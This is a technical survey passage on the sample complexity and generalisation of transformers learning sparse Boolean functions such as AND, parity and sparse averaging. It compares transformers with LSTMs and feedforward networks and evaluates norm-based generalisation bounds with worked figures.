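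Soft attention can compute whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. Chiang and Cholak showed this with a transformer that has two layers, two heads per layer and nine dimensions. Its first layer computes the proportion of ones by giving all tokens equal attention. A feedforward network then marks the position whose number equals the count of ones, and the second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. The transformer was right on every string they tested, with lengths from 1 to 1,000, but its confidence is very low. For even n, the output before conversion to a probability is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c > 0 is a constant. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the predicted probability differs from 1/2 by about 0.0000004.

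Chiang and Cholak remove this weakness with layer normalisation, which can rescale the tiny output to a fixed size if it omits the small constant that implementations add to the denominator. Neither Hahn's theorem nor the bounds of Edelman and colleagues cover this form of normalisation, because it is not Lipschitz.

Without such rescaling, a transformer with small weights can compute PARITY only with outputs that vary by order 1/n². A single constant function therefore approximates the whole network to any accuracy ε much larger than 1/n². A cover that distinguishes even from odd inputs needs ε of order 1/n², and at that accuracy a norm-based log-covering number, which grows like 1/ε², grows like n⁴.

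## Experiments on learning sparse functions

The construction of the AND head doesn't show whether training finds such weights, or how many examples it needs to find them. Edelman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on artificial data in which three of the T bits determine the label.

### The AND of three random positions

In each trial, Edelman and colleagues picked three positions at random, drew m strings of T random bits and labelled each string with the AND of the bits at those positions. Each bit was 1 with probability 0.794, the cube root of 1/2, so about half of the labels were 1. The model had one layer, 16 heads, trained position vectors and about 10⁵ parameters. They trained it with Adam for 1,000 steps, each on the whole training set. They ran 40 trials for each combination of 18 lengths T from 100 to 1,100 and 16 training-set sizes m from 50 to 200.

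Every run reached 100% accuracy on its training set, so trials were judged on 10,000 new strings. A trial succeeded if its accuracy on these strings exceeded 99% at any point during training. The threshold for a given T is the smallest m at which at least 80% of trials succeeded. It was about 70 sequences at T = 300, and Edelman and colleagues found that it grew like log T.

How well can this grid distinguish log T from other growth rates? The table starts from 70 sequences at T = 300 and shows what four growth laws would predict at the ends of the range:

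| Threshold proportional to | T = 100 | T = 300 | T = 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 57 | 70 | 86 |
| (log T)² | 46 | 70 | 106 |
| √T | 40 | 70 | 134 |
| T | 23 | 70 | 257 |

The training-set sizes were spaced 10 apart, so linear growth would be obvious and √T growth easy to spot. Telling log T from (log T)² is harder, since they differ by one or two grid steps at either end. This matters because the covering bound for the AND head gives a sample size between (log T)² and (log T)³ once the head's weights grow with T.

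The covering bound may grow in proportion to T when position vectors are trained, as they were in these models. The observed growth was not linear, so training evidently did not use all the freedom this allowed. The bound also required far more data than the experiments used, about 300,000 sequences at T = 1,000 even without its constants, while the largest training set in the grid had 200.

Seventy examples is close to the minimum, since by the counting argument of the previous section no learner can reliably identify three positions out of 300 from fewer than 23 labels. A simple rule that strikes out every position that is 0 in some example with label 1 comes close to the transformer's performance. The relevant positions always survive. An irrelevant position survives 70 examples with probability ((1 + 0.794)/2)⁷⁰, or about 0.0005, so at T = 300 the rule finds exactly the right three positions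 at least 85% of the time. It is impressive that a general-purpose model with 10⁵ parameters needs no more data than this. But the rule also shows that the AND is an easy target, because each relevant bit is correlated with the label on its own. The label is never 1 when that bit is 0, and it is 1 in 63% of cases when the bit is 1.

### Unstable training near the threshold

Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. Edelman and colleagues therefore gave each trial up to five runs and counted it as a failure only if all five failed. If runs succeed independently, an 80% success rate per trial corresponds to only about 28% per run.

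The experiments used the 10,000 held-out strings to choose among restarts and among points within each run. All runs fit the training data perfectly, so the 70 training examples alone could not distinguish good runs from bad ones. The threshold is therefore the number of examples at which training can find the AND, and a single run would need more to find it reliably. A generalisation bound, by contrast, has to hold for the failed runs too. At T = 300 and m = 50, many of the trained models fit their training set but did badly on new strings.

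To see what a successful model had learned, Edelman and colleagues trained a single-head version on 300 strings of 50 bits, with positions 5, 20 and 30 relevant. For each of 100 test strings, the attention weights at the [CLS] position were close to zero on all irrelevant positions. The weights on the relevant positions varied with the input, unlike in the proof's AND construction, where they are equal and fixed.

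### A majority of nine bits

Trauger and Tewari tested their claim that sequence length need not affect the generalisation gap. The label was the majority vote of 9 hidden bits, and the model was a single layer with two heads, an embedding dimension of 64 and fixed position vectors. They trained on 300 strings for 200,000 epochs, at ten sequence lengths from T = 20 to T = 200, with five runs at each length. Models at larger T started overfitting only after long training.

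For each length T, they plotted the largest generalisation gap among the five runs, measured at each run's best epoch. They also plotted the largest sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and the best accuracy. Neither the gap nor the sum showed a trend, and accuracy levelled off as T increased.

This agrees with their theorem, but also with the older bound of Edelman and colleagues. With fixed weight norms, that bound grows like √log(mT), which rises by only 12% between T = 20 and T = 200 at m = 300. The worst of five runs is too noisy to reveal such a small increase. Similarly, a head that gives 90% of its attention to nine fixed positions needs scores about twice as large at T = 200 as at T = 20, but that growth could easily disappear in the weight plot, which sums over all the weights of the model. The experiment is evidence against a gap that grows in proportion to T, or even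 to √T, over this range.

### Parity, where data is cheap and computation is not

Replacing the AND of s bits with their parity hardly changes the number of examples a learner needs to identify the positions, because the number of candidate sets stays the same.

Finding the set can be hard, because any wrong set of positions predicts the parity correctly on exactly half of all strings, even if it contains all the relevant positions but one. Single bits also give no information about the parity. If the labels have no errors, linear algebra solves the problem quickly from roughly T examples. If they have errors, the fastest known algorithms take time that grows like T raised to a power proportional to s. Gradient descent has a similar difficulty because it uses averages over batches of examples. Kearns proved in 1998 that a learner given only averages, with slight noise, needs on the order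 of T^s of them.

Edelman and colleagues nevertheless found that their one-layer transformers learned parities of three bits in strings of T = 10 and T = 15 bits. In all ten runs at each length, the loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a while, then dropped abruptly as the accuracy rose to 100%. The experiment tests only computation, because each step used a fresh batch of 2,048 strings. There are only 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so at T = 10 the model had seen practically every possible input after a few steps.

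A follow-up, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), showed that the abrupt drop also occurs in networks without attention. Ordinary feedforward networks and networks that multiply linear functions of the input together learned sparse parities in the same way, on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to 4 were relevant. The transformers were less robust than the other networks. The number of training steps grew at roughly the rate that the lower bound for noisy averages requires.

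Barak and colleagues found that the abrupt drop follows steady progress in the weights that is not visible in the loss, rather than a random search for the right set. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron in a feedforward network has equal weights on 41 bits. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity of four bits is, up to sign, their product y, and the neuron is active when most of the 41 bits are +1. The change in the weight on bit x_i depends on the average of y·x_i over the examples that activate the neuron.

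- If x_i is relevant, it appears twice in y·x_i and cancels out, which leaves a product of three bits.
- If x_i is irrelevant, y·x_i is a product of five bits.

A majority vote correlates weakly with a product of three bits and much more weakly with a product of five. The two averages are −0.0016 and 0.00013, counting inactive examples as zeros. The weights on the relevant bits therefore move about 12 times as fast as the others from the first step. The loss stays flat at first because knowing only some of the bits in a parity doesn't help predict it, and it falls only once the relevant weights dominate.

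The signal is tiny, though. Each example contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the average, so it takes about 190,000 fresh examples before an average of −0.0016 is as large as its random error. Seventeen labels could in principle be enough to identify the four positions. The two figures differ because the smaller reflects the data the problem requires and the larger reflects the computation gradient descent requires. Covering numbers measure only the data requirement.

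### How many examples do transformers use?

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained on fixed datasets instead of a stream of new examples, which makes it possible to compare the two requirements. The table adds the results of Edelman and colleagues at T = 15:

| T | s | Possible sets of positions | Fewest labels that could identify the set | Transformers trained on parity |
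|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 455 | 9 | learned it from a stream of new examples |
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | 13 | learned it |
| 40 | 4 | 91,390 | 17 | learned it from 2,500 examples, overfitted on 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 27 | no good generalisation |

The transformers needed 60 to 150 times the minimum number of examples at T = 40, and about 3 times the minimum for the AND at T = 300. Even so, 2,500 examples are far fewer than the 190,000 in the calculation for a single neuron, so that calculation can't fully describe a transformer that reuses its training set. Bhattamishra and colleagues expect some related mechanism, but say that the details are unclear. They got transformers and recurrent networks to generalise on parities only with Adam, not with plain stochastic gradient descent.

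On small training sets they regularly saw grokking, in which training accuracy rises well before accuracy on new data. With 5,000 examples, the model's accuracy on new strings stayed at chance while it fitted part of its training set, and caught up later. Sparse parity has since become a common test case for this effect. For instance, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses parities of 3 bits out of 40 and a one-layer transformer modelled on that of Barak and colleagues.

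### The same tasks for recurrent networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues mainly compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory. On parities of 4 bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training set but stayed near 50% on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised well and transformers did not. An LSTM can compute this parity by flipping one bit of memory whenever it reads a 1, whereas Hahn's result shows why attention has difficulty with functions that depend on every symbol.

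LSTMs' preference for full parity and transformers' preference for sparse parity both appeared on a single dataset of 15,000 strings. The label was the parity of all the bits in half of the strings and the parity of four bits in the other half, and the first bit indicated which rule applied. LSTMs fitted all the training data, but on new strings they predicted only the full parity correctly. Transformers predicted the sparse parity correctly but did no better than chance on the full parity, so their training accuracy was about 75%.

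The difference between transformers and LSTMs was clearer when some training labels were wrong. Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of the training labels for the sparse parity. Transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean new data, while their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, which is what a model that had learned the rule and ignored the errors would score. Some began to memorise the errors much later. On random functions that depend on 5 of 50 input bits, with 10% of the labels wrong, transformers generalised perfectly on all ten datasets, while LSTMs stayed below 75% accuracy.

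Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a cause in sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random string changes the output. The full parity has sensitivity 1, and a function of s out of T bits has at most s/T. They found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs with random weights do. For strings of five bits, about one random LSTM in 30,000 computed the full parity, and none of 10 million random transformers did. Transformers also learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs when both memorised 1,000 strings with random labels.

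Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the inductive bias in the title of Edelman and colleagues' paper, because it concerns which functions a network tends towards. But Bhattamishra and colleagues do not think low sensitivity directly explains success on sparse functions, and two of their results limit the claim. On two datasets of film reviews, the trained transformers were no less sensitive than the LSTMs. The transformers' advantage on sparse functions mostly disappeared when the strings varied in length.

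In that last test, they inserted a random number of meaningless filler symbols between the bits. The label depended on, for example, the first and third bits once the fillers were removed. Both kinds of network did well on strings up to a length of about 40 for parity and 100 for majority, and both failed on longer ones. The construction of Edelman and colleagues suggests why attention loses its advantage here. Its query vector picks out fixed positions, but the fillers move the relevant bits to different positions in each string, so a model has to count bits to find the third one.

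### Errors in the input

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, added noise to the inputs instead of the labels. They computed each label from the original string, then flipped bits of the string at random, and asked whether the trained model would be right on clean strings.

Transformers kept their advantage over LSTMs when the target was the majority of 3 or 5 hidden bits, with strings of 20 to 50 bits and 2,000 examples. Peters and colleagues trained 300 models of each kind with different settings, and at modest error rates the median transformer beat the best LSTM. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 from corrupted inputs more often than LSTMs.

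On random functions of 5 to 8 bits, however, the transformers usually failed, although their accuracy on corrupted data was close to the best possible. This happened because the best rule for corrupted inputs may differ from the rule that produced the labels. For example, the label might be the AND of three bits that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each bit might then be flipped with probability 0.25. If the corrupted bits are all 1, the original bits were all 1 with probability 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore always 0, and a model that minimises its loss on such data will never learn the AND. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits, the functions researchers test most often, are exceptions because the original rule is also the best rule for corrupted inputs.

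Most of these failures reveal little about attention, because the model found the best rule for its training distribution. Peters and colleagues designed a fairer test, a function for which the original rule and a much less sensitive one are almost equally accurate on corrupted inputs. Transformers converged on the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the original rule, but because they memorised the training set. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that rewards sensitivity, transformers learned the original rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range.

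### Learning one group of positions at a time

Knowing only some of the relevant positions doesn't help a model predict parity, but it does help with most sequence data. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) adapts an experiment by Yüksel and colleagues in which the next symbol depends on three groups of earlier positions, with some groups mattering more than others. Its version trains on datasets of fixed size and compares each trained model with ideal predictors that use only the most important group, the two most important, or all three. With little data, the model ended up close to the predictor that uses one group, and as the dataset grew, it came to match those that use more.

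Such data has no single threshold like the 70 sequences for the AND. A training set too small for the model to learn all the relevant positions can still be large enough for it to learn the important ones, and the trained model is then a sparser function than the one that generated the data.

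## Comparisons with feedforward and recurrent networks, and the effect of training

LSTMs did worse than transformers on functions of a few bits, but the experiments do not show why. The LSTM may be unable to represent the function, it may need more examples, or training may fail to find good weights. Theorems can distinguish these causes, but most of them concern tasks in which the relevant positions change between inputs, whereas the sparse functions of Edelman and colleagues depend on the same positions in every input.

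### Averaging the tokens on a list

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) study a task called sparse averaging in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*. Each of the T tokens carries a data vector with d entries and a list of s positions. The correct output at a token is the average of the data vectors at the positions on its list. For example, if token 7 carries the list {3, 900}, its correct output is the average of the data vectors of tokens 3 and 900.

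One attention head can do this with an embedding dimension of order d + s·log T. The construction resembles the repaired AND head. Every position gets a random code as its key, and a feedforward network before the head turns each list into a query vector that has inner product 1 with the keys on the list and at most 1/2 with all others. Multiplying the query by 2 log(4T/ε), which is about 21 for T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, then limits irrelevant tokens to at most ε/4 of the attention.

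To keep its error below 1/(2s), a feedforward network that reads the whole input at once needs at least Td/2 units in its first layer, whatever the later layers compute. With fewer units, some change to the data vectors leaves the first layer's output unchanged. Adding this change to a blank input and subtracting it give two inputs for which the network produces the same output. After scaling, some token's data vectors in the two inputs are opposite and have length 1. If a list names that token, the correct answers differ by 2/s, so the network's error is at least 1/s on one of the two inputs. For T = 1,000 and d = 64, the bound is 32,000 units.

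A recurrent network needs at least (T − 1)/2 bits of memory, even for s = d = 1. Suppose the data come in the first half of the sequence and the lists in the second. Halfway through, the network has not yet received the lists that specify which data it needs, so its memory has to hold all the data.

These lower bounds constrain recurrent networks less than feedforward ones. For T = 1,000 the minimum memory is 500 bits, which fits into sixteen 32-bit numbers. Sanford and colleagues also trained all three kinds of network on 1,000 sequences with T = 20, s = 3 and d = 4, and only attention did well on new sequences. For these values, the theorems require at least 40 hidden units in the feedforward network and 10 bits of memory in the recurrent one. The feedforward network had 256 hidden units and the LSTM had two layers of 800, so the theorems don't explain why they failed. They may need more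 training examples than attention does.

### How many sequences each architecture needs

Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, prove such a difference with no limit on computing power. They replace the average with an unknown function g of the s listed tokens and assume a two-layer network with k neurons can approximate g. They also study a simple version in which all tokens in a sequence carry the same list, which still varies between sequences.

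Their transformer has one attention layer with s heads, and each head retrieves one token from the list. Among weights of limited norm, the learner picks those with the lowest training loss. If we leave out constants, logarithms and a factor that clipping the output removes, its expected squared error on new data exceeds the error of approximating g by at most

√( (k·s(d + s) + s³ + s·d²) / m ).

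The sequence length T appears only in the logarithms. For s = 3, d = 10 and k = 100, the numerator is 4,227, and 3,900 of this comes from the feedforward network that learns g. Finding the right tokens accounts for the remaining 327.

The number of heads matters because a head returns an average of tokens, and the average of two vectors does not determine their lengths. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues take g to be the sum of the squared lengths of the s tokens. With H heads, the error is at least 1 − (s + d)H/(sd), where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean. For s = 3 and d = 100, the error is at least 0.66 with one head and 0.31 with two. Sparse averaging needs only one head because its target is an average.

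For feedforward networks they prove a lower bound on the simple version with s = 1, Gaussian tokens and labels of the form u·x_t, where t is the listed position and u is an unknown vector of length 1. Whatever the network's width, the error for the worst u is at least

1 − m/(Td).

With T = 1,000 and d = 10, a network trained on 1,000 sequences still has an error of at least 0.9, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. A learner that knew the form of the labels could find u from ten sequences by solving ten linear equations.

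The proof assumes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Once training has converged, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient for each row of first-layer weights is a weighted sum of the m training inputs, so the row must be one too. The network's output on a new input therefore depends on only m directions of a space with Td dimensions, and most of the label's variation lies in the other directions. This holds even if the later layers contain attention. The network is at a disadvantage because its first layer has separate weights for every position and must learn u again at each one.

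Recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every position, can learn the simple version. The list is available at the first token, so the network only has to store s tokens as it reads them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that the number of sequences needed grows only as a power of log T, provided the newly computed part of the memory depends very little on the old memory.

When each token has its own list, a recurrent network that represents the task must have weights whose norm grows roughly like √T. Memorising m training sequences takes a norm that grows like a power of m and does not depend on T. A learner that prefers small weights will therefore memorise if m is below some power of T. The results for the two versions of the task are:

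| Lists | Feedforward | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all tokens of a sequence | at least about Td | power of log T | power of log T |
| Different for each token | at least about Td | at least T^c | power of log T |

The theorem gives no value for the exponent c. If c were 0.1, the lower bound for a million tokens would be four sequences. The experiments of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues add some support. With d = 10 and different lists, recurrent and feedforward networks needed many more samples as T grew. With one shared list, recurrent networks came much closer to transformers.

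### How the choice of task decides the result

Sparse averaging suits attention because it consists of looking up tokens in pairs, a query and a key. Sanford and colleagues also constructed a task that suits attention poorly. Each token is a whole number, and the output at a token is 1 if its number and two numbers in the sequence add up to a multiple of M. A single attention layer can do this only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision grows almost in proportion to the sequence length T. If each token needs one partner instead of two, one head of dimension 3 is enough. They conjecture that the task remains hard with extra layers, but show that small transformers can do it when the two partners are neighbours or all three numbers are close together in the sequence. They expect language to contain mostly these easier cases.

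Neither separation covers sparse variable creation, in which the s positions are the same for every input. For an AND of three fixed positions, a recurrent network needs a way to track its position and one bit of memory to record whether any relevant bit has been 0. A feedforward network can add up the three bits with three weights of size 1, so their absolute values sum to 3 at any T. Maurey's argument, applied to the T weights, gives a log-covering number of at most (9/ε²)·log(2T + 1) if the cover only has to be close on average over the sample. This bound also grows only like log T, and the weights need not grow with T, whereas those of the AND head must.

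Attention is therefore not the only architecture that combines low capacity in T with sparse functions. In these theorems, it differs from the others in that it can select different tokens for each input and position without storing the whole sequence. The feedforward network also needs a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Weight decay limits the sum of the squares instead, which leaves the problem of the m directions.

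### Gradient descent on token selection

The separations so far compare the best weights, or those with the lowest training loss. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses training by gradient descent. The task is sparse averaging with a single list per sequence, and the transformer has one head with trainable matrices W_QK and W_V. The analysis assumes independent Gaussian tokens, a random list for each sequence, weights that all start at zero, and gradient steps on the exact expected loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

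With these assumptions no position is special, and the symmetry simplifies training enormously. Suppose each position has its own coordinate in the embedding. Then W_QK always remains a multiple C of one fixed matrix, which gives every listed token a score C higher than the others. W_V remains a multiple of the matrix that copies the data. Only two numbers change, and each listed token gets the attention weight

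1 / (s + (T − s)e^(−C)).

At the start of training, C is 0 and every token gets 1/T of the attention. The multiple in W_V quickly rises to nearly 1, and C then keeps growing. For T = 200 and s = 3, the listed tokens together hold 90% of the attention when C reaches 6.4. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss falls below any ε > 0 after a number of steps that grows like 1/ε.

Giving each position its own coordinate requires an embedding dimension of at least T. The main theorem instead uses random position codes, which reduce the dimension to order d + s·log T. The model averages its output over freshly drawn codes, which restores the symmetry. The theorem limits the step size to order 1/T, so its bound on the number of training steps grows like T³ or slightly faster.

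The trained head also works on longer sequences, provided the codes have enough dimensions for them. If its loss is ε at length T₁, its loss at a greater length T₂ is at most of order ε(T₂/T₁)². In simulations, Wang and colleagues trained on 200 tokens and tested on 250 to 400. The error went to zero with new codes at every step, but it did not with one fixed set of codes.

Their claim that fully connected networks "cannot" do the task concerns what these networks can represent, and the stated bound is weak. A network with fewer than Td first-layer units has an expected squared error of at least (T − s)/(Ts(T − 1)). For T = 200, s = 3 and d = 5 this is 0.0016, while always predicting zero gives 1.67. The same proof gives a larger bound for narrower networks. A first layer of width w loses at least Td − w directions of the input, and each lost direction adds at least (T − s)/(Ts(T − 1)) to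 the error. The bound is then nearly a fraction 1 − w/(Td) of the error from always predicting zero. Too few units therefore cause the same kind of error as too few training sequences.

### Attention weights that grow without limit

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a general classification problem with labels +1 and −1. A query vector p, which plays the role of the [CLS] token, scores the tokens of each sequence, and a fixed vector v turns their attention-weighted average into a prediction. The best token x_t has the largest y(v·x_t), where y is the correct label, so the loss is smallest when all the attention goes to that token.

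The softmax never quite reaches this. However large the scores are, doubling p reduces the leakage further once the best token has the highest score. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite p, and the question becomes in which direction p grows. The answer is the solution of a max-margin problem, as in a support vector machine:

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_best − k_t) ≥ 1 for every other token t in every sequence,

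where k_t is the key of token t. The solution separates the best tokens from the rest with the smallest possible query vector.

Tarzanagh and colleagues' most general proof of this is for the p that minimises the training loss among all p of norm at most R, as R grows. Their results for gradient descent are weaker. With a single training sequence whose other tokens are all equally good, p converges to the max-margin direction from any start. In general, p may converge to a direction that selects tokens that are better than their closest rivals but not necessarily the best overall, and the proof requires p to start with a large norm and close to that direction. The results don't require a particular width, but some p must be able to separate the chosen tokens from the others. The results for training v and p together concern norm-limited minimisers, not gradient descent.

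Max-margin selection partly supports the covering approach. If the [CLS] vector has one non-zero entry, the (2,1)-norm of W_QK is the length of the query vector p. Among query vectors that select the same tokens with the same gap in scores, training then tends towards the one with the smallest norm-based bound. Attention also becomes sparse, because p selects a single token per sequence, though the position of that token may differ between sequences.

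The difficulty is that the length of the query p goes to infinity during training. With T = 1,000 tokens and a score gap of 12 between the selected token and the rest, at most 0.6% of the attention weight leaks to the other tokens. Increasing the gap to 24 barely changes the head's output, but it doubles the length of p and quadruples the sample size that the norm-based bound requires. In practice the growth is slow. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the leakage, so with a constant step size the gap grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching 24 takes about 160,000 times as long as reaching 12.

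A similar trend appears in real training. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, for 400 epochs. The norm of the combined query-key matrix in the last layer grew, and the [CLS] token's attention concentrated on fewer of the 256 image patches.

### Weights that barely move

In the lazy regime the network is so wide that tiny changes to very many weights are enough to fit the data. The trained model then stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. Mwigo and Dasgupta (2026), in *Generalization Bound for a Shallow Transformer Trained Using Gradient Descent*, use this to derive a bound for a trained transformer in three steps:

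- They define the class of transformers whose weights lie in a small neighbourhood of the starting point.
- They bound its Rademacher complexity.
- They bound the training loss that gradient descent reaches, given conditions on the width, the learning rate and the structure of the data.

Together these give a limit on the expected loss on new data, which a bound on the generalisation gap alone does not. This limit shrinks more slowly than 1/m. Mwigo and Dasgupta conclude that wide, shallow transformers in this regime generalise much like their linear approximations, and their tests on text and images agree with the theory.

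Related results differ in how they keep the weights near their starting values. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention* (Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2023) analyses gradient descent on one layer with many heads. It requires conditions on the starting weights and a realisability condition, which roughly means that weights not too far from the start can fit the data. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) studies a version of gradient descent that moves the weights back into a fixed ball whenever a step takes them out. The average training loss over τ steps then falls like 1/√τ, down to an error that depends on the width. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. The optimisation error does not depend on T, whereas for recurrent networks it can grow exponentially with T. The bound in *Unifying Learning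 Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) holds for any training method, provided the final weights lie in the lazy ball.

The assumption behind these proofs also excludes token selection. If a head starts with equal scores for 1,000 tokens and training changes no score by more than 0.1, no token can get more than 0.13% of the attention. Many heads together can still fit a complicated function, but none focuses on a few positions as the AND head does. The lazy bounds therefore apply to a different kind of solution from the one Edelman and colleagues describe.

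### From training to norm limits

Covering bounds usually assume limits on the norms. Li and colleagues, for instance, assume constants that limit the spectral norm of every matrix. One can instead measure the norms after training and choose the limit then, as Sakai and Imaizumi do with their Schatten index. This loosens the bound slightly but keeps it valid for the trained model, though it doesn't explain why the model's norms should be small.

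Weight decay gives a simple explanation. Let the training objective be the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ contains all the weights. If training ends with an objective no higher than at θ = 0, where the loss is L₀, then

‖θ‖² ≤ 2L₀/λ.

With weight decay λ = 0.01 and L₀ = 0.69, the loss from giving both answers to a yes/no question equal probability, the norm of all the weights together is at most 11.8. Stopping early has a similar effect. In gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the weights can move at most √(t·L₀) from the start, where t is the number of steps times the step size and L₀ is now the loss at the start. At t = 100 this is 8.3. Neither bound depends on the architecture, but both limit the Frobenius norm, and the (2,1)-norm of a matrix with 768 columns can be 28 times as large. The early-stopping bound also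 doesn't apply to Adam, which rescales the gradient.

A limit on how far training moves the weights is useful even when the starting weights are large. Let W_QK = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the starting matrix. Every function in the cover can contain the same W₀, so only Δ needs covering. If W₀ is the 768 × 768 identity matrix and training changes one row by a vector of length 1, the (2,1)-norm used in covering the scores falls from about 768 to 1. W₀ must not depend on the training sample, but it may come from pretraining on other data, as when BERT is fine-tuned on a few thousand sentences. The spectral norm of the full W_V still appears in the bound.

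The analysis of training by Wang and colleagues could give a much tighter generalisation bound than one based on the norm of the weights alone. In their simulation with T = 200, the position codes have 170 entries, and W_QK ends up close to C times the identity on these coordinates. At C = 6.4 its (2,1)-norm is about 1,090. Even with the other norms set to 1 and the constants left out, the bound of Edelman and colleagues falls below 1 only at about 27 million sequences. But in the theory of training, only two numbers ever change. If each is rounded to one of 1,000 values, there are a million combinations. For a loss between 0 and 1, the union bound then guarantees a generalisation gap of at most 0.1, plus rounding error, from about 900 sequences.

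This small cover is valid only if training stays within the two-number family, and the theorem proves that it does for the exact expected loss. On a finite sample, some positions appear on the lists more often than others, so the symmetry that keeps all other weights at zero no longer holds. A complete argument would have to bound how far the sample moves the weights away from the family. Wang and colleagues leave the number of samples needed as an open problem.

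## How large the bounds are for real models

For a head whose W_QK and W_V are both 768 × 768 identity matrices, the single-head bound of Edelman and colleagues was 9.9 at a million sequences of 1,000 tokens, even without its constants. This is a realistic width: BERT-base and GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, both represent each token by 768 numbers. For other numbers of sequences, the same head has the bound

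√8 · 768 · √(log(mT)/m) ≈ 2,172 · √(log(mT)/m).

The table gives its value for sequences of T = 1,000 tokens. Two rows correspond to public text collections. OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, has 9 billion tokens, and Amber has 1.2 trillion.

| Sequences m | Bound without constants | Bound with constants | Head dimension 64, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 | 2,850 | 1.7 |
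| 9 million (OpenWebText) | 3.5 | 1,000 | 0.61 |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 315 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 billion (Amber) | 0.33 | 95 | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.12 | 34 | 0.02 |

The third column includes the constants that the toy head left out, which multiply the bound by 288. The last column uses matrices with the shape of a head in BERT-base. W_V then has 64 columns and a (2,1)-norm of 64, while W_QK has rank 64 and a norm of about 222 if its rows are equally long. These smaller matrices lower the bound by a factor of almost 6, but with the constants it is still 6 at ten billion sequences. Once the constants are included, every bound in the table is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

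These figures are for one head with a fixed readout. In a deep model, the extra heads and the growth of errors from layer to layer make the bound far larger. Trained matrices can also have spectral norms above 1, and sequences cut from the same document are not independent.

However, a bound of 9.9 is only an upper limit, so it does not show that the head generalises badly. A different proof may give a smaller upper limit for the same functions, as the grid on the weights did for a head of this size.

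### Do the bounds move in the right direction?

Defenders of norm-based bounds can argue that the constant doesn't matter, because a bound that rises and falls with the true gap still identifies what generalisation depends on. Sakai and Imaizumi's BERT comparison relies on this idea, since it looks only at how the bounds grow with model size. The argument can be tested by training many networks and comparing the bounds with the gaps.

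In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested how well complexity measures rank networks by generalisation gap. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two sets of small images, varying seven settings such as depth, width and batch size, and stopped every run at the same training loss. For each network they computed about 40 complexity measures, many taken from bounds. For each measure, they scored pairs of networks +1 if the network with the larger measure also had the larger gap, and −1 if it had the smaller gap. The average score, Kendall's τ, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance.

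A measure can score well by tracking a single setting. For example, one that ranks networks by depth alone, and orders networks of equal depth at random, reaches τ = 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowers the depth-only measure's score to 0.11.

Many norm-based measures ranked the networks in the wrong order. The product of the layers' spectral norms was among the worst, with a strongly negative correlation, so networks with a larger product tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Measures of sharpness, which record how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best. None of the networks contained attention, but the product of spectral norms appears in bounds for both convolutional networks and deep transformers, where it limits how much later layers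 can magnify an error.

The bounds can grow with the number of training examples m, even though every bound has √m in its denominator, because the numerator can grow faster. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer feedforward networks on images of handwritten digits, with one example per gradient step, until 99% of the training images had a large margin. The test error fell like m^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least like m^0.4, the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the bounds built from these norms grew at least like m^0.68. With sixteen times the data, the test error therefore fell to about 30% of its previous value while the bounds rose more than sixfold.

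The effect was weaker with larger batches. It also matters little for parameter-counting bounds, which depend only logarithmically on the norms. It could affect the single-head attention bound, which is proportional to the norm of W_QK divided by √m and would rise with more data if that norm grew faster than √m.

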